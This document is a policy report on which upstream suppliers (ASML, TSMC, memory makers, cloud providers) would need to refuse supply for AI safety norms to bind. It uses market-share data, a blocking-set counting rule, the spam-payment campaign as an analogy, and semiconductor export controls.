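# Chokepoints for enforcing AI safety norms: which upstream providers must take part

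## What an upstream chokepoint is and who stands at each one

Upstream chokepoints are the places in the AI supply chain where a few companies provide something that every developer of large models needs, such as advanced chips or the machines that make them. Anyone who wants developers to follow a rule can try to enforce it by getting those companies to withhold supply. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about 100 billion yuan (US$14 billion) on Nvidia's AI chips in 2026 if the US government let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China. Without that permission, Nvidia had to withhold the H200, thereby enforcing a US export control. The purpose of that control is to keep advanced hardware from a competing country, regardless of how safely the buyer builds its models.

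A norm here is a rule of conduct for AI developers, set by a law, a contract or a voluntary commitment. An upstream provider is a company that supplies something a developer needs to build, run or distribute a model, and a layer is one kind of supply, such as chip manufacture or cloud rental. A layer is a chokepoint only if developers cannot avoid it and few providers control it. For example, three companies take most of the world's cloud revenue, but a developer with enough money can build its own data centre instead, which weakens the case for calling cloud rental a chokepoint.

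### From the lithography machine to the published model

The chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch firm ASML as the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that production of the most advanced chips relies on. EUV technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor could not appear quickly. The paper adds that some analysts think older equipment could also produce high-end chips, though much less efficiently.

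Foundries use these machines to manufacture chips that other companies design. Taiwan's TSMC is by far the largest. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts its share of foundry revenue at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, which is a record according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share* puts it at 73% for the same quarter, up from 65% two years earlier. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected TSMC to reach only 44% in 2026, but used a wider definition of the market that includes companies manufacturing their own designs.

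These figures cover all chips, including power controllers for laptops, so they probably understate TSMC's share of the chips that matter for AI. Sastry and colleagues cite 2020 shares of roughly 90% for TSMC and 10% for Samsung among foundries working at 10 nanometres and below (a smaller number denotes a more advanced process). Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that processes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A customer turned away by TSMC would struggle to find capacity elsewhere. Samsung was still working to raise the proportion of usable chips from its 2-nanometre process, according to Counterpoint Research, and SMIC, the Chinese foundry in third place, was running at 93.7% of capacity in the first quarter.

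An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it in the same package. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States share practically all HBM revenue, though the split between them can shift quickly. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) reports that SK hynix's share fell from 58% to 50% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while Samsung's rose by twelve points. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026*, traces this estimate to Counterpoint Research. The HBM estimates leave no share for the Chinese producer CXMT, but it had 9% of revenue in ordinary memory in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

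TSMC also does advanced packaging, the separate step that joins processor and memory. Zeng reported in March 2026 that TSMC had raised its capacity target for CoWoS, its packaging method, to 125,000 wafers a month.

The chip designers that use these factories include Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Sastry and colleagues estimate that Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI models train), but their sources date from 2021 and 2023 and exclude custom AI chips, for which orders have since surged. Server makers and resellers then buy chips and sell them on, often inside finished machines. This layer of the supply chain is probably the hardest to measure, because it has many firms and a server can change hands more than once before anyone trains a model on it.

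The next chokepoint is the data centre, where most developers rent their computing power. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google together took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, compared with 63% in the third quarter of 2025 in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Other providers have much smaller shares. CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025; Google Grows, AWS’ Lead Narrows* ranks Alibaba fourth and Oracle fifth, with 3%. Cloud spending is a rough guide to who rents out AI chips, because it also pays for websites and databases. Neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, have a larger share of that market than of cloud spending overall. One of them, CoreWeave, went from almost no revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in two years, according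 to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Some developers own their machines instead. Elon Musk's company xAI was running 100,000 Nvidia chips in its Colossus system by December 2024.

| Layer | Leading providers | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | sole maker | 2024 | Sastry and colleagues |
| Foundry, all chips | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | 72.5%, 5.9%, 5.4% | Q2 2026 | TrendForce |
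| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33%, 18% (rounded) | Q2 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Data-centre GPU design | Nvidia | over 90% | 2021–2023 | Sastry and colleagues |
| Cloud rental, all uses | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 28%, 21%, 14% | Q4 2025 | TechInsights |

Sastry and colleagues count only some tens of organisations that develop frontier models. These models reach users by two routes. A developer that keeps the weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) to itself lets customers send requests through a programming interface, which the developer or a cloud partner operates. A developer that publishes the weights usually places them on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download a copy. Access to finished models can undo a refusal further upstream, because a company that cannot buy a certain chip may still be able to use models trained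 on better ones. For example, an entry in Cen and colleagues' data lists ByteDance as using OpenAI's models under a licence from Microsoft's Azure cloud, though the entry reflects the date of its source article and may no longer hold.

### Why chips are easier to withhold than data or weights

The usual case for enforcing norms through compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs models, comes from Sastry and colleagues. They rate the ingredients of AI (compute, data, algorithms and skilled people) and the trained model itself on four properties, and only compute rates high on all four.

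Compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place, with the power supply and cooling to match. The buildings can cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and require permits. One estimate the paper cites put the number of data centres above 100 megawatts at only about 140 in 2023. But nobody can tell from outside whether a data centre is running a training run or other work, so a regulator needs the operator to monitor its customers and report what it learns, which raises privacy problems.

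Computing power is excludable. Anyone who wants to use a chip must possess it or rent it from someone who does, and the possessor can always cut off the network connection or the power. Two customers also cannot use the same processing capacity at the same time. Data, algorithms and published weights are different because a copy costs almost nothing and survives the deletion of the original. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

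Compute is also measurable. An inspector can count chips and rate them by operations per second, memory and the speed of the links between them, so a rule can specify a threshold. No comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team.

Finally, few firms make it, and they cannot expand quickly. This property is the most likely to change, and the paper warns that market conditions could shift. So far, though, the foundry layer has become more concentrated, with TSMC's share up eight percentage points since the paper came out.

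Trained models score high on concentration in this comparison, because few organisations can produce them, but low on detectability. A single copy runs on relatively little hardware, and thieves or the developer itself can spread copies widely. If a norm applies only after training, enforcers therefore have to find every copy, which is harder than finding the one very large building where the training run takes place.

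Sastry and colleagues list several limits to this argument. Better algorithms and chips steadily reduce the hardware that a given capability requires. Some dangerous models are narrow and need little compute. Controls also give customers a motive to smuggle, disguise their purchases or build their own supply chain. The paper therefore recommends that governments leave small-scale computing alone, and its nineteen authors disagree about which of its proposed mechanisms would be desirable. Given these limits, compute controls are strongest against frontier-scale training and nearly useless against something like a small image generator that runs on a home computer.

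### What a provider can do, and who wants it done

A provider can help enforce a norm in four ways. It can refuse to sell or provide service. It can report what it sees, for example that a customer has rented enough chips for a very large training run. It can verify a customer's claims by checking who the customer is, who owns it and whether its workload matches the description. Or it can set conditions and continue supply only while the customer meets them.

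Sastry and colleagues offer examples of each, some much closer to ready than others. For reporting, they suggest that cloud companies disclose large uses of training compute and that governments keep an international registry of AI chips. Verification might use monitoring that confirms certain facts about a workload without exposing the customer's data. Some of their conditions would be built into the hardware, such as a physical limit on how many chips a buyer can link together, or a requirement that several parties consent before a training run proceeds. Parts of this still need basic research. Verification by cloud companies is closer to ordinary business practice. Lennart Heim, one of the paper's lead authors, has since proposed with other colleagues that these companies act as intermediaries between regulators and developers.

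A provider's useful options depend on what it can see. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents the supply of models and datasets as a directed graph, with an arrow from each component to anything built from it. An organisation generally knows its immediate suppliers and perhaps a few steps beyond them, but not what happens further away. The paper leaves compute out of its model, but chip manufacturers plainly have the same difficulty seeing downstream. TSMC knows that it is making processors for Nvidia, but it does not ordinarily know which laboratory will train what on them. A foundry's refusal is therefore powerful but blunt, because it affects the chip designer and all the designer's customers at once. A cloud company knows each customer's account, bill and pattern of use, and can cut off one customer while keeping the others. A hosting site can examine the model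 itself, but only after the training run is over and perhaps after the first downloads.

Conditions also become harder to enforce further down the supply chain. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses requiring a model's original developer to limit how others may modify it. (The paper calls that developer "upstream", but in this report the upstream companies are the developer's own suppliers.) Such a limit is workable while the developer runs the model on its own servers, but once the weights are public, others can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards.

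A provider can refuse to supply a customer because of a government order, a contract or its own policy, and the source affects how long the refusal lasts. Export controls are government orders. Nvidia may dislike them and lobby against them, but it faces legal penalties if it ships anyway. Its American competitors face the same penalties, so Nvidia doesn't have to fear losing the business to them.

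A contract binds only the companies that signed it, and it can either require a provider to keep supplying a customer or allow it to refuse. According to Cen and colleagues' data, OpenAI committed in October 2025 to buying an additional $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft. Whether Microsoft could suspend those services over a safety violation would depend on the wording of the agreement, and doing so would put the order at risk.

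A provider's own policy is the easiest to adopt or drop. Sastry and colleagues mention Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a US defence contract, after its employees protested. The customer was a military rather than an AI developer, and the norm concerned military use. No law or contract required Google to leave or would have stopped it from coming back.

### A map of 4,520 organisations

Market shares describe one layer at a time. The most ambitious source on the ties between layers is Cen and colleagues' mapping paper of November 2026. It represents organisations as nodes in a graph, with a directed edge from each supplier to each organisation it supplies.

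They started from 36 model providers, including OpenAI, DeepSeek and Hugging Face. A program searched Google for each one, using words such as "partnership" and "investment", month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. This produced more than 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. A language model read every document twice and extracted pairs of related organisations, with the type and direction of each relationship and the passage supporting it. After removing duplicates and organisations that appeared fewer than three times, the researchers had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 relationships between them. Of 50 random entries they checked by hand, 45 were correct in every field, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that had disappeared or were otherwise impossible to check.

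So the extraction seems sound, but coverage is the larger worry. About 80% of the ties rest on a single document, private deals are missing, and the searches ran in English from San Francisco. They also started from model developers, so the map is densest around them and thinner towards the chip factories.

That bias shows when the researchers rank organisations by importance. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most ties, and TSMC is not in the top fifteen. SpringRank, which uses the direction of the ties to estimate how far upstream an organisation stands, puts TSMC first, followed by the chip company Groq and the neocloud Crusoe. SpringRank is a much better guide to dependence, because TSMC sells directly to few AI companies but nearly all the others get their supply through those few.

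Cen and colleagues measure concentration partly with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is also used in competition law. The index is Σ *s*ᵢ², where *s*ᵢ is organisation *i*'s share of all ties, and its reciprocal is the number of equal-sized organisations that would give the same result. The whole network of 3,677 companies is as concentrated as one with 51 equal-sized companies. The compute and hardware slice is the most concentrated, with 18.4 equal-sized equivalents among 740 companies, and concentration has trended upward since late 2023 even as new firms joined.

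Eighteen equal suppliers would hardly amount to a chokepoint, but the index here counts reported relationships, so a press release about a pilot project weighs as much as a year's output of processors. Cen and colleagues expect revenue to show higher concentration, and it does. The same formula gives the equivalent of about 1.9 equal suppliers for TrendForce's foundry shares and about 2.6 for EconoTimes' shares of high-bandwidth memory. Even revenue doesn't measure how badly a developer would suffer if one supplier stopped, since that depends on how much the remaining suppliers could deliver. The counting rule in the next section is meant to account for this.

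The map adds most by showing which companies hold several roles at once. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months of the data, with investment reported in every month and the supply of goods or services in 39. Google and Anthropic appear together in 44 months, also linked by investment, supply and partnership. Nvidia has invested in xAI, which trains its models on Nvidia's chips. In September 2025 ASML, which is at the very top of the chain, invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral AI, for a stake of about 11% and a seat on a committee that advises on Mistral's strategy.

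If a provider owns part of a developer, refusing it service reduces both the provider's sales and the value of its stake. But an investor with a say in the developer's decisions can press for safer conduct without cutting off service. Microsoft and Google also train their own models, so if either stopped serving a rival laboratory in the name of safety, outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was enforcing a norm or trying to weaken a competitor.

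## How to count the providers that must take part

The number of providers needed to enforce a norm depends first on how much the developer needs. Call this amount D, measured in whatever the layer sells, such as wafers, chips or hours of computing. When some providers refuse to serve the developer, the norm binds only if the spare supply of the others, the holdouts, plus whatever the developer can supply itself, is less than D.

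Spare supply is what a provider could deliver to this developer in the time available. Market share is a poor measure of it, because a provider may have sold most of its output in advance. SMIC, for example, was running close to full capacity in early 2026, so it could have supplied little to a customer that TSMC turned away unless it dropped an existing customer.

### The rule with five providers

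Take five providers with spare supplies of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 units, and a developer with no supply of its own. (These numbers, like the dollar amounts further on, are illustrative.)

| Developer's need (D) | Smallest blocking set | Supply left on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | all five providers | 0 |
| 26 | the largest three | 25 |
| 60 | the largest two | 45 |

A developer that needs 10 units can get them from any one of the five, so even the smallest provider can defeat the norm by not taking part. If the developer needs 26 units, it falls just short once the three largest refuse to supply it. If it needs 60, two refusals are enough.

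Rearranging the rule shows that the refusing providers must control a supply R > S + O − D, where S is the spare supply of all providers together and O is the developer's own supply. Adding up the providers from the largest down until the total exceeds S + O − D gives the smallest blocking set. For D = 26, the total must exceed 74, and the three largest providers together have 75.

The less compute a developer needs, the more providers must take part. A frontier training run uses so many chips that a few refusals could stop it, whereas a company could probably retrain a published model slightly using one small neocloud's spare chips. Compute controls are weak against small projects partly because these are hard to detect, but the counting rule is a separate reason. Even if every provider knew exactly what its customers were doing, nearly all of them would have to act on that knowledge to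 stop a small project.

The size of the blocking set doesn't show whether a particular provider is indispensable. At D = 26, the largest provider could meet the whole need by itself, so the norm fails if it holds out, even if the other four refuse to supply. The norm still binds if only the provider with 25 units holds out. At D = 60, no provider can defeat the norm by holding out alone, and several pairs could enforce it without the others, including the providers with 25 and 20 units.

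A developer can also raise the number of providers that must take part by building its own supply. If the developer that needs 60 units already owns 20, it still has access to 65 after the two largest providers refuse, so a third provider must refuse too.

Electricity regulators use a similar calculation, the pivotal-supplier test, to find power companies that could push up prices. A company is pivotal if all the others together cannot meet demand without it. A common version of the test divides the other companies' capacity by demand, and a result below 1 means the company is pivotal. In the 60-unit example, the largest provider scores 70/60, or about 1.17, so it isn't pivotal alone. The two largest together score 45/60, or 0.75, so they are jointly pivotal. A blocking set is the smallest group that is jointly pivotal.

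The electricity test identifies companies whose withdrawal is sufficient to cause a shortage, but a norm also depends on companies whose withdrawal is necessary to cause one. At D = 26, the norm cannot bind without the largest provider, even though that provider's score of 70/26 is far from pivotal in the regulators' sense.

AI developers can also shift their demand over time more easily than electricity customers can. Power grids have little storage and most customers hardly change their use from one hour to the next, so a regulator can treat demand as nearly fixed. A developer that expects a refusal can stockpile chips, which last for years, or train more slowly. If the developer that needs 60 units accepts a training run twice as long, its need falls to roughly 30 and the blocking set grows from two providers to three. Better training algorithms have the same effect. Any count therefore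 needs a date and a deadline for the training run.

### Choosing which layer to close

A developer needs every layer, since a processor is useless without memory and a powered building to house it. Closing one layer is therefore enough to stop the developer, and an enforcer would naturally choose the layer with the smallest blocking set. If the choice were between one foundry, three memory makers and eight cloud companies, the enforcer would start with the foundry.

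This reasoning works only for layers that the developer cannot bypass. Buying chips and renting them are alternatives, so closing one route sends the developer to the other. If closing sales requires three sellers to refuse, and closing rental requires eight cloud companies to refuse, the enforcer needs all eleven. The foundry could close both routes by refusing, but that is too blunt to use against a single developer. The layer with the smallest blocking set is therefore not always the right one to close.

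Enforcing a norm at one point in the chain can also lead companies elsewhere to do less about safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it. Each one's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds, and they share revenue that rises with the final level of safety.

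With simple values in Laufer and colleagues' formulas (cost coefficients of 1, and revenue of 2 per unit of safety, split equally), regulating only one company can make the product less safe. Without regulation, each company adds 0.5 and the product reaches a safety level of 1.0. If a regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.9, the creator can stop spending on safety because the specialist will still meet the requirement, and the product ends up at 0.9. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards on both companies can avoid this. The companies they analyze build models and don't supply hardware, so the result applies only loosely to hardware suppliers, but a chip seller could similarly stop checking its customers if it expected the cloud companies to do so.

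### The banks behind email spam

Some of the best evidence on choosing a layer comes from a campaign against spam. It aimed to enforce trademark law, rules on selling prescription drugs and the card networks' own conditions against online shops that sold medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software.

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. They visited the sites and traced the companies that registered the domain names and ran the servers. They also placed more than 100 orders and obtained the transaction records for 76. These records identified the bank that received the money on the shop's behalf.

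Only 13 banks handled the 76 payments, and three of them served the shops behind more than 95% of the goods that the spam advertised. Domain registration was concentrated too: one Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. The layers differed much more in how easily a spammer could replace a provider. There were about 900 accredited registrars, and a new domain cost less than a dollar in bulk. Thousands of companies offered hosting, some for as little as $30 a month. But a new merchant account took days or weeks of checks, and the payment company held back part of the shop's revenue to cover later claims.

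Registrars and hosts had plenty of spare supply for spammers, but banks had very little, because few would knowingly take such customers. Further orders over the next four months supported this. Many shops had changed banks by then, but Levchenko and colleagues found only one bank not already on their list.

They doubted that anyone could quickly persuade the banks to stop, since the sales might be legal where those banks operated. They proposed instead that American banks, which issue cards to many of the shoppers, refuse to settle certain transactions with blacklisted foreign banks. Test purchases could update the blacklist faster than the shops could open new accounts.

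Visa and the affected brand owners soon tried something close to this. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and toughened its fines for banks. Brand owners began making test purchases and passing the evidence to the card networks, which pressed the bank to act. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes (the businesses that ran the shops and paid spammers a commission) over two years, with 429 successful orders. It recorded what happened to each programme after one of its merchant accounts went out of use, and compared accounts that had drawn complaints with those that had not.

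| Programme's next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Went through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| No further successful order | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints mostly led programmes to switch banks. The proportion of accounts with no further successful order was only slightly higher among those with complaints than among those without. For pharmacies it was lower (13% against 18%). For pirated software it was much higher, at 38%, but that was only six of 16 accounts. Switching was still expensive, because a programme could lose more than $1 million in revenue that its old bank had held back.

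The table does not include the stronger evidence that payment cuts can end a business. Late in 2011, a large software maker complained about the whole range of programmes selling pirated software and pursued each new account they opened. One programme told its sales partners that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a member of a Russian forum soon wrote that all the software programmes had closed. Savage (2013), who worked on both studies, later said that 90% had folded. He described the action against pharmacies as less focused and less comprehensive, though it still had a significant effect.

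The surviving programmes relied partly on gaps in the complaint process. Only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand, so two programmes removed the complaining company's software and went on selling other brands, and their banks kept serving them. The share of pharmacy payments carrying a false business category rose from about a tenth at the start of the study to almost half in its last eight months. One software programme took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers, but this also drove away real customers. One of their sales partners complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

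The three banks in the original study were not a blocking set, because when the software programmes lost them, eleven others appeared in the payment records, including large ones in the United States and Europe. The programmes were hurt by pressure on every bank at once, which only the card networks could apply. Visa and Mastercard were the only two networks with enough Western customers, and both could fine or expel a member bank. The smallest blocking set was therefore these two networks, one layer above the banks that the study had first identified.

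It also mattered that shoppers had few other ways to pay. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) examined the leaked database of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch.

AI developers would be harder to stop than spammers. A spammer needs a bank for every sale, but a developer no longer needs its chips once training ends and it has the weights. A small online order was enough to identify a spammer's bank, but no test order can reveal who is running a forbidden training run. Large laboratories can also afford to switch providers at a cost that would ruin a small online shop. The closest parallel to a spammer in AI is a business that needs continuing service, such as the model-hosting site Civitai,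 which came under pressure from card processors.

### What makes a provider join

Each provider in a blocking set has to find refusal worthwhile. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, studied the legal version of this problem. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who could refuse to approve a fraudulent client's books. According to Boatright's (2007) summary, Kraakman thought this liability was justified only when direct penalties on the wrongdoer are ineffective, gatekeepers have too little market incentive to act on their own, and legal rules can make them deter misconduct reliably at low cost.

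Catastrophic AI risks plausibly meet the condition about direct penalties, because a fine after a catastrophe comes too late and the damage could exceed anything the developer owns. The market condition also looks easy to meet, since providers earn money by supplying. The conditions on reliability and cost are harder to meet. A provider that the developer can replace is not a reliable gatekeeper, however honest it is, so the counting rule applies here too. A provider's costs as a gatekeeper depend on what it can see, which favours a cloud company over a foundry.

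The comparison with accountants and lawyers also has limits. They read a client's documents before a deal closes, and they apply a definition of fraud that courts have developed over many years. A chip seller usually has neither such documents nor a settled definition of unsafe training to apply.

Even gatekeepers with these advantages have mixed motives. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, notes that they depend financially on the clients they are meant to monitor, and that they may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. Large transactions also involve several gatekeepers, and legal theory had overlooked how their duties depend on one another, according to the *Virginia Law Review* article *Multiple Gatekeepers*. If closing any one layer of the AI supply chain is enough, every provider can argue that a different layer should do it.

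A simple condition brings these motives together. A provider joins if

*pF + G > M + E*

where *F* is the penalty for supplying a developer in breach of the norm, *p* is the chance that the provider is caught and has to pay it, *G* is what the provider gains if refusal weakens a rival, *M* is the profit margin it loses by refusing, and *E* is the fall in the value of any stake it owns in the developer.

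Suppose the penalty is $10 billion, the chance of detection is 30%, and refusing to supply would lose the provider $2 billion in margin. With no stake and no rivalry, the provider refuses, because the expected penalty of $3 billion is larger than the loss. Now suppose it owns part of the developer, and refusing would take $2 billion off the value of its shares. Refusing would then cost it $4 billion, more than the expected penalty, so it would keep supplying. The chance of detection would have to exceed 40% for it to refuse, compared with 20% for a provider with no stake. This matters for companies like Amazon, which supplies Anthropic and has invested in it.

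The assumed 30% chance of detection may be too high. In *TEEBFT*, Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou (2025) model whether cloud companies would conspire to steal secrets from sealed areas of their processors. They assume a 15% chance of detection, based on an estimate by the economists Bryant and Eckard that a price-fixing cartel has a 13% to 17% chance of being caught each year. At 15%, the expected penalty in the example is only $1.5 billion, so even the provider without a stake would keep supplying. A frontier training run is probably harder to conceal than a price agreement, but competition authorities already look for cartels.

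The $10 billion penalty is also large by past standards. Shamis and colleagues cite Equifax's $575 million settlement after a data breach. A penalty of that size would not outweigh a $2 billion margin even if detection were certain. In their model, most of the deterrence comes from a fall in the company's share price. A 7.5% fall would cost the owners of a $1.8 trillion company $135 billion. Investors may well react less to news that a cloud company had served an unsafe laboratory, because the customers who trusted it with their data would have lost nothing.

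### Why the last holdout earns the most

The margin a provider gives up by refusing grows as others refuse. Suppose the developer that needs 10 units divides its order among the willing providers in proportion to their spare supply. When all five sell, the smallest provides 1 unit. It provides about 1.4 units if the largest refuses, 2.2 after a second refusal, 4 after a third, and all 10 once the other four have refused.

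At a margin of $0.2 billion per unit, refusing to sell would cost this provider $0.2 billion if it joined first and $2 billion if it joined last. The $2 billion excludes the extra profit it could make by raising its price as the only seller left. If the expected penalty is $1.5 billion, the provider would be willing to join while at least one other was still selling, but not as the last, even though the norm needs all five providers. A provider that had joined earlier would also want to leave once all the others were in.

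The economist Scott Barrett studied a similar difficulty in environmental treaties. No world government can make a country sign, so he asked which treaties would be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In his 1994 model, a treaty can keep many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than countries would achieve separately. When it would achieve much more, few countries join, because each would rather benefit from the others' pollution cuts without making its own.

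One remedy is to penalize providers that stay out. The Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer restricted trade in those substances with countries outside the treaty. Providers could do the same through the supply chain. A chip seller could stop supplying any neocloud that kept serving the developer, much as Visa could threaten a bank. A neocloud that had to choose between one customer and its supply of processors would probably give up the customer.

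Barrett's countries differ from AI providers in two ways. First, providers in one jurisdiction share a government that can order them all to refuse, so they face his problem only when the blocking set crosses a border. Second, each country's cut reduces pollution a little, whereas in the 10-unit example the first four refusals achieve nothing except perhaps a higher price. This could encourage a provider that cares about the norm, since its refusal may decide the outcome, but it could also discourage providers from acting first, since they would lose business for nothing if another provider kept supplying. Treaties often deal with this by taking effect only after a minimum number of countries have joined, and providers could make their commitments conditional in the same way.

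A small need takes more providers to block, and it is also harder to detect because fewer providers have to conspire to supply it. In the formula that Shamis and colleagues use, if each conspirator independently has a probability *q* of exposing the scheme, a group of *K* has a probability of 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K* of being exposed. In the five-provider example, supplying 60 units takes at least three holdouts, while one can supply 10. With *q* at 5.3%, a group of three would be exposed about 15% of the time, but a single company only 5.3% of the time. Shamis and colleagues also show that conspirators would recruit the companies with the least to lose. For an AI norm, those would probably be companies with few assets to fine or headquarters beyond the enforcer's reach.

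### When refusal is too attractive

The gain from weakening a rival can lead a provider to over-enforce the norm by refusing to supply a compliant developer. Suppose a developer has kept to the norm, so the provider faces no penalty for supplying it, and refusing would cost the provider $2 billion in margin. If the provider also trains competing models and expects to earn an extra $3 billion from the developer's stranded customers, it profits by refusing, and it could cite safety as the reason.

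By contrast, a stake in the developer makes a provider less willing to refuse. If the same refusal also cut the value of the provider's shares in the developer by $2 billion, the total cost of $4 billion would exceed the gain, and the provider would continue to supply. A cloud company could therefore be too lenient with a laboratory it partly owns and too harsh with that laboratory's competitors.

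Raising the penalty would not correct both errors, because it would make the company stricter with its partner but also give it more reason to cut off a competitor whenever that competitor's conduct was in doubt. It would be safer for someone with no stake in either laboratory to decide whether a developer has broken the norm, and for the provider only to carry out the refusal.

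## Chip factories and the machines that equip them: ASML, TSMC and their governments

The US government has used chip factories and their toolmakers to enforce a ban on exporting the most advanced chips, and the machines to make them, to companies in China. It imposed the ban for national security, not AI safety, but the ban is still a good test of the counting rule because no other layer has so few providers.

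### What an EUV machine does

A lithography machine projects the image of a patterned mask onto a wafer. The finest line it can print in one exposure has a width of roughly

*k*λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and *k* is a factor that skilled engineers can bring down to about 0.3. The generation before EUV uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres. The best DUV machines reach an NA of 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer, so the industry calls them immersion machines. They can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. A standard EUV machine, with light of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, can print lines of about 12. (The "7" in "7-nanometre process" is a marketing label and matches no width on the chip.)

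A factory without EUV can still make finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. SMIC uses this method. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that SMIC's 7-nanometre lines widely use immersion machines from ASML and the Japanese company Nikon.

EUV light is hard to produce and steer. A laser generates it by hitting droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany, and the light source from a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013. Nikon and Canon, ASML's Japanese rivals, gave up on EUV.

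Besides printing circuit patterns, a chip factory must deposit thin films, etch them and inspect the result. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, make much of this equipment. Tokyo Electron competes with them in deposition and etching, and supplies nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive resist for EUV. Another Japanese company, Lasertec, makes the tools that inspect EUV masks using EUV light. A factory that lacked any of these tools would struggle to make chips, even if it had all the others.

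### Why Washington needed The Hague and Tokyo

For EUV machines, the counting rule gives one provider, ASML. The Dutch government has withheld permission to export ASML's EUV machines to China since 2019, under pressure from the first Trump administration.

Older equipment was harder to control. In October 2022 BIS, the US export control office, barred American toolmakers from supplying advanced Chinese factories and American citizens from helping to run them. ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling. Cutting off immersion lithography required both ASML and Nikon, neither of them American, to stop sales. Cutting off etching and deposition equipment required Tokyo Electron to stop as well as the American companies. The US rules therefore cost American toolmakers sales while Chinese factories could still buy from foreign suppliers.

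Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in January 2023 but published no joint text. Each government then wrote its own rules on its own schedule.

| Date | Government | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | EUV machines for China |
| October 2022 | United States | American tools and staff for advanced Chinese factories |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment |
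| September 2023 | Netherlands | Newer immersion machines and some deposition tools |
| October 2023 | United States | More kinds of equipment |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Two older immersion models |
| December 2024 | United States | Many foreign-made tools containing American chips |

BIS's October 2023 rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, partly followed controls by US allies. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes the rule's additions as an apparent attempt to match what Japan and the Netherlands had just restricted.

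Japan's rules took effect nine months after the first American ones, and the Dutch rules nearly eleven. ASML could also ship some restricted machines under existing licences until the end of 2023. Chinese customers used the time to stockpile machines. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, according to the company's accounts. Many of the machines were for ordinary chips that no rule covered, and some filled orders from before the controls, so not all of these sales were leakage. But Welch and Schneider (2024) suggest in *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* that the stockpile had made the December 2024 rules partly obsolete on arrival. They call the delay deeply harmful and also blame concessions to industry.

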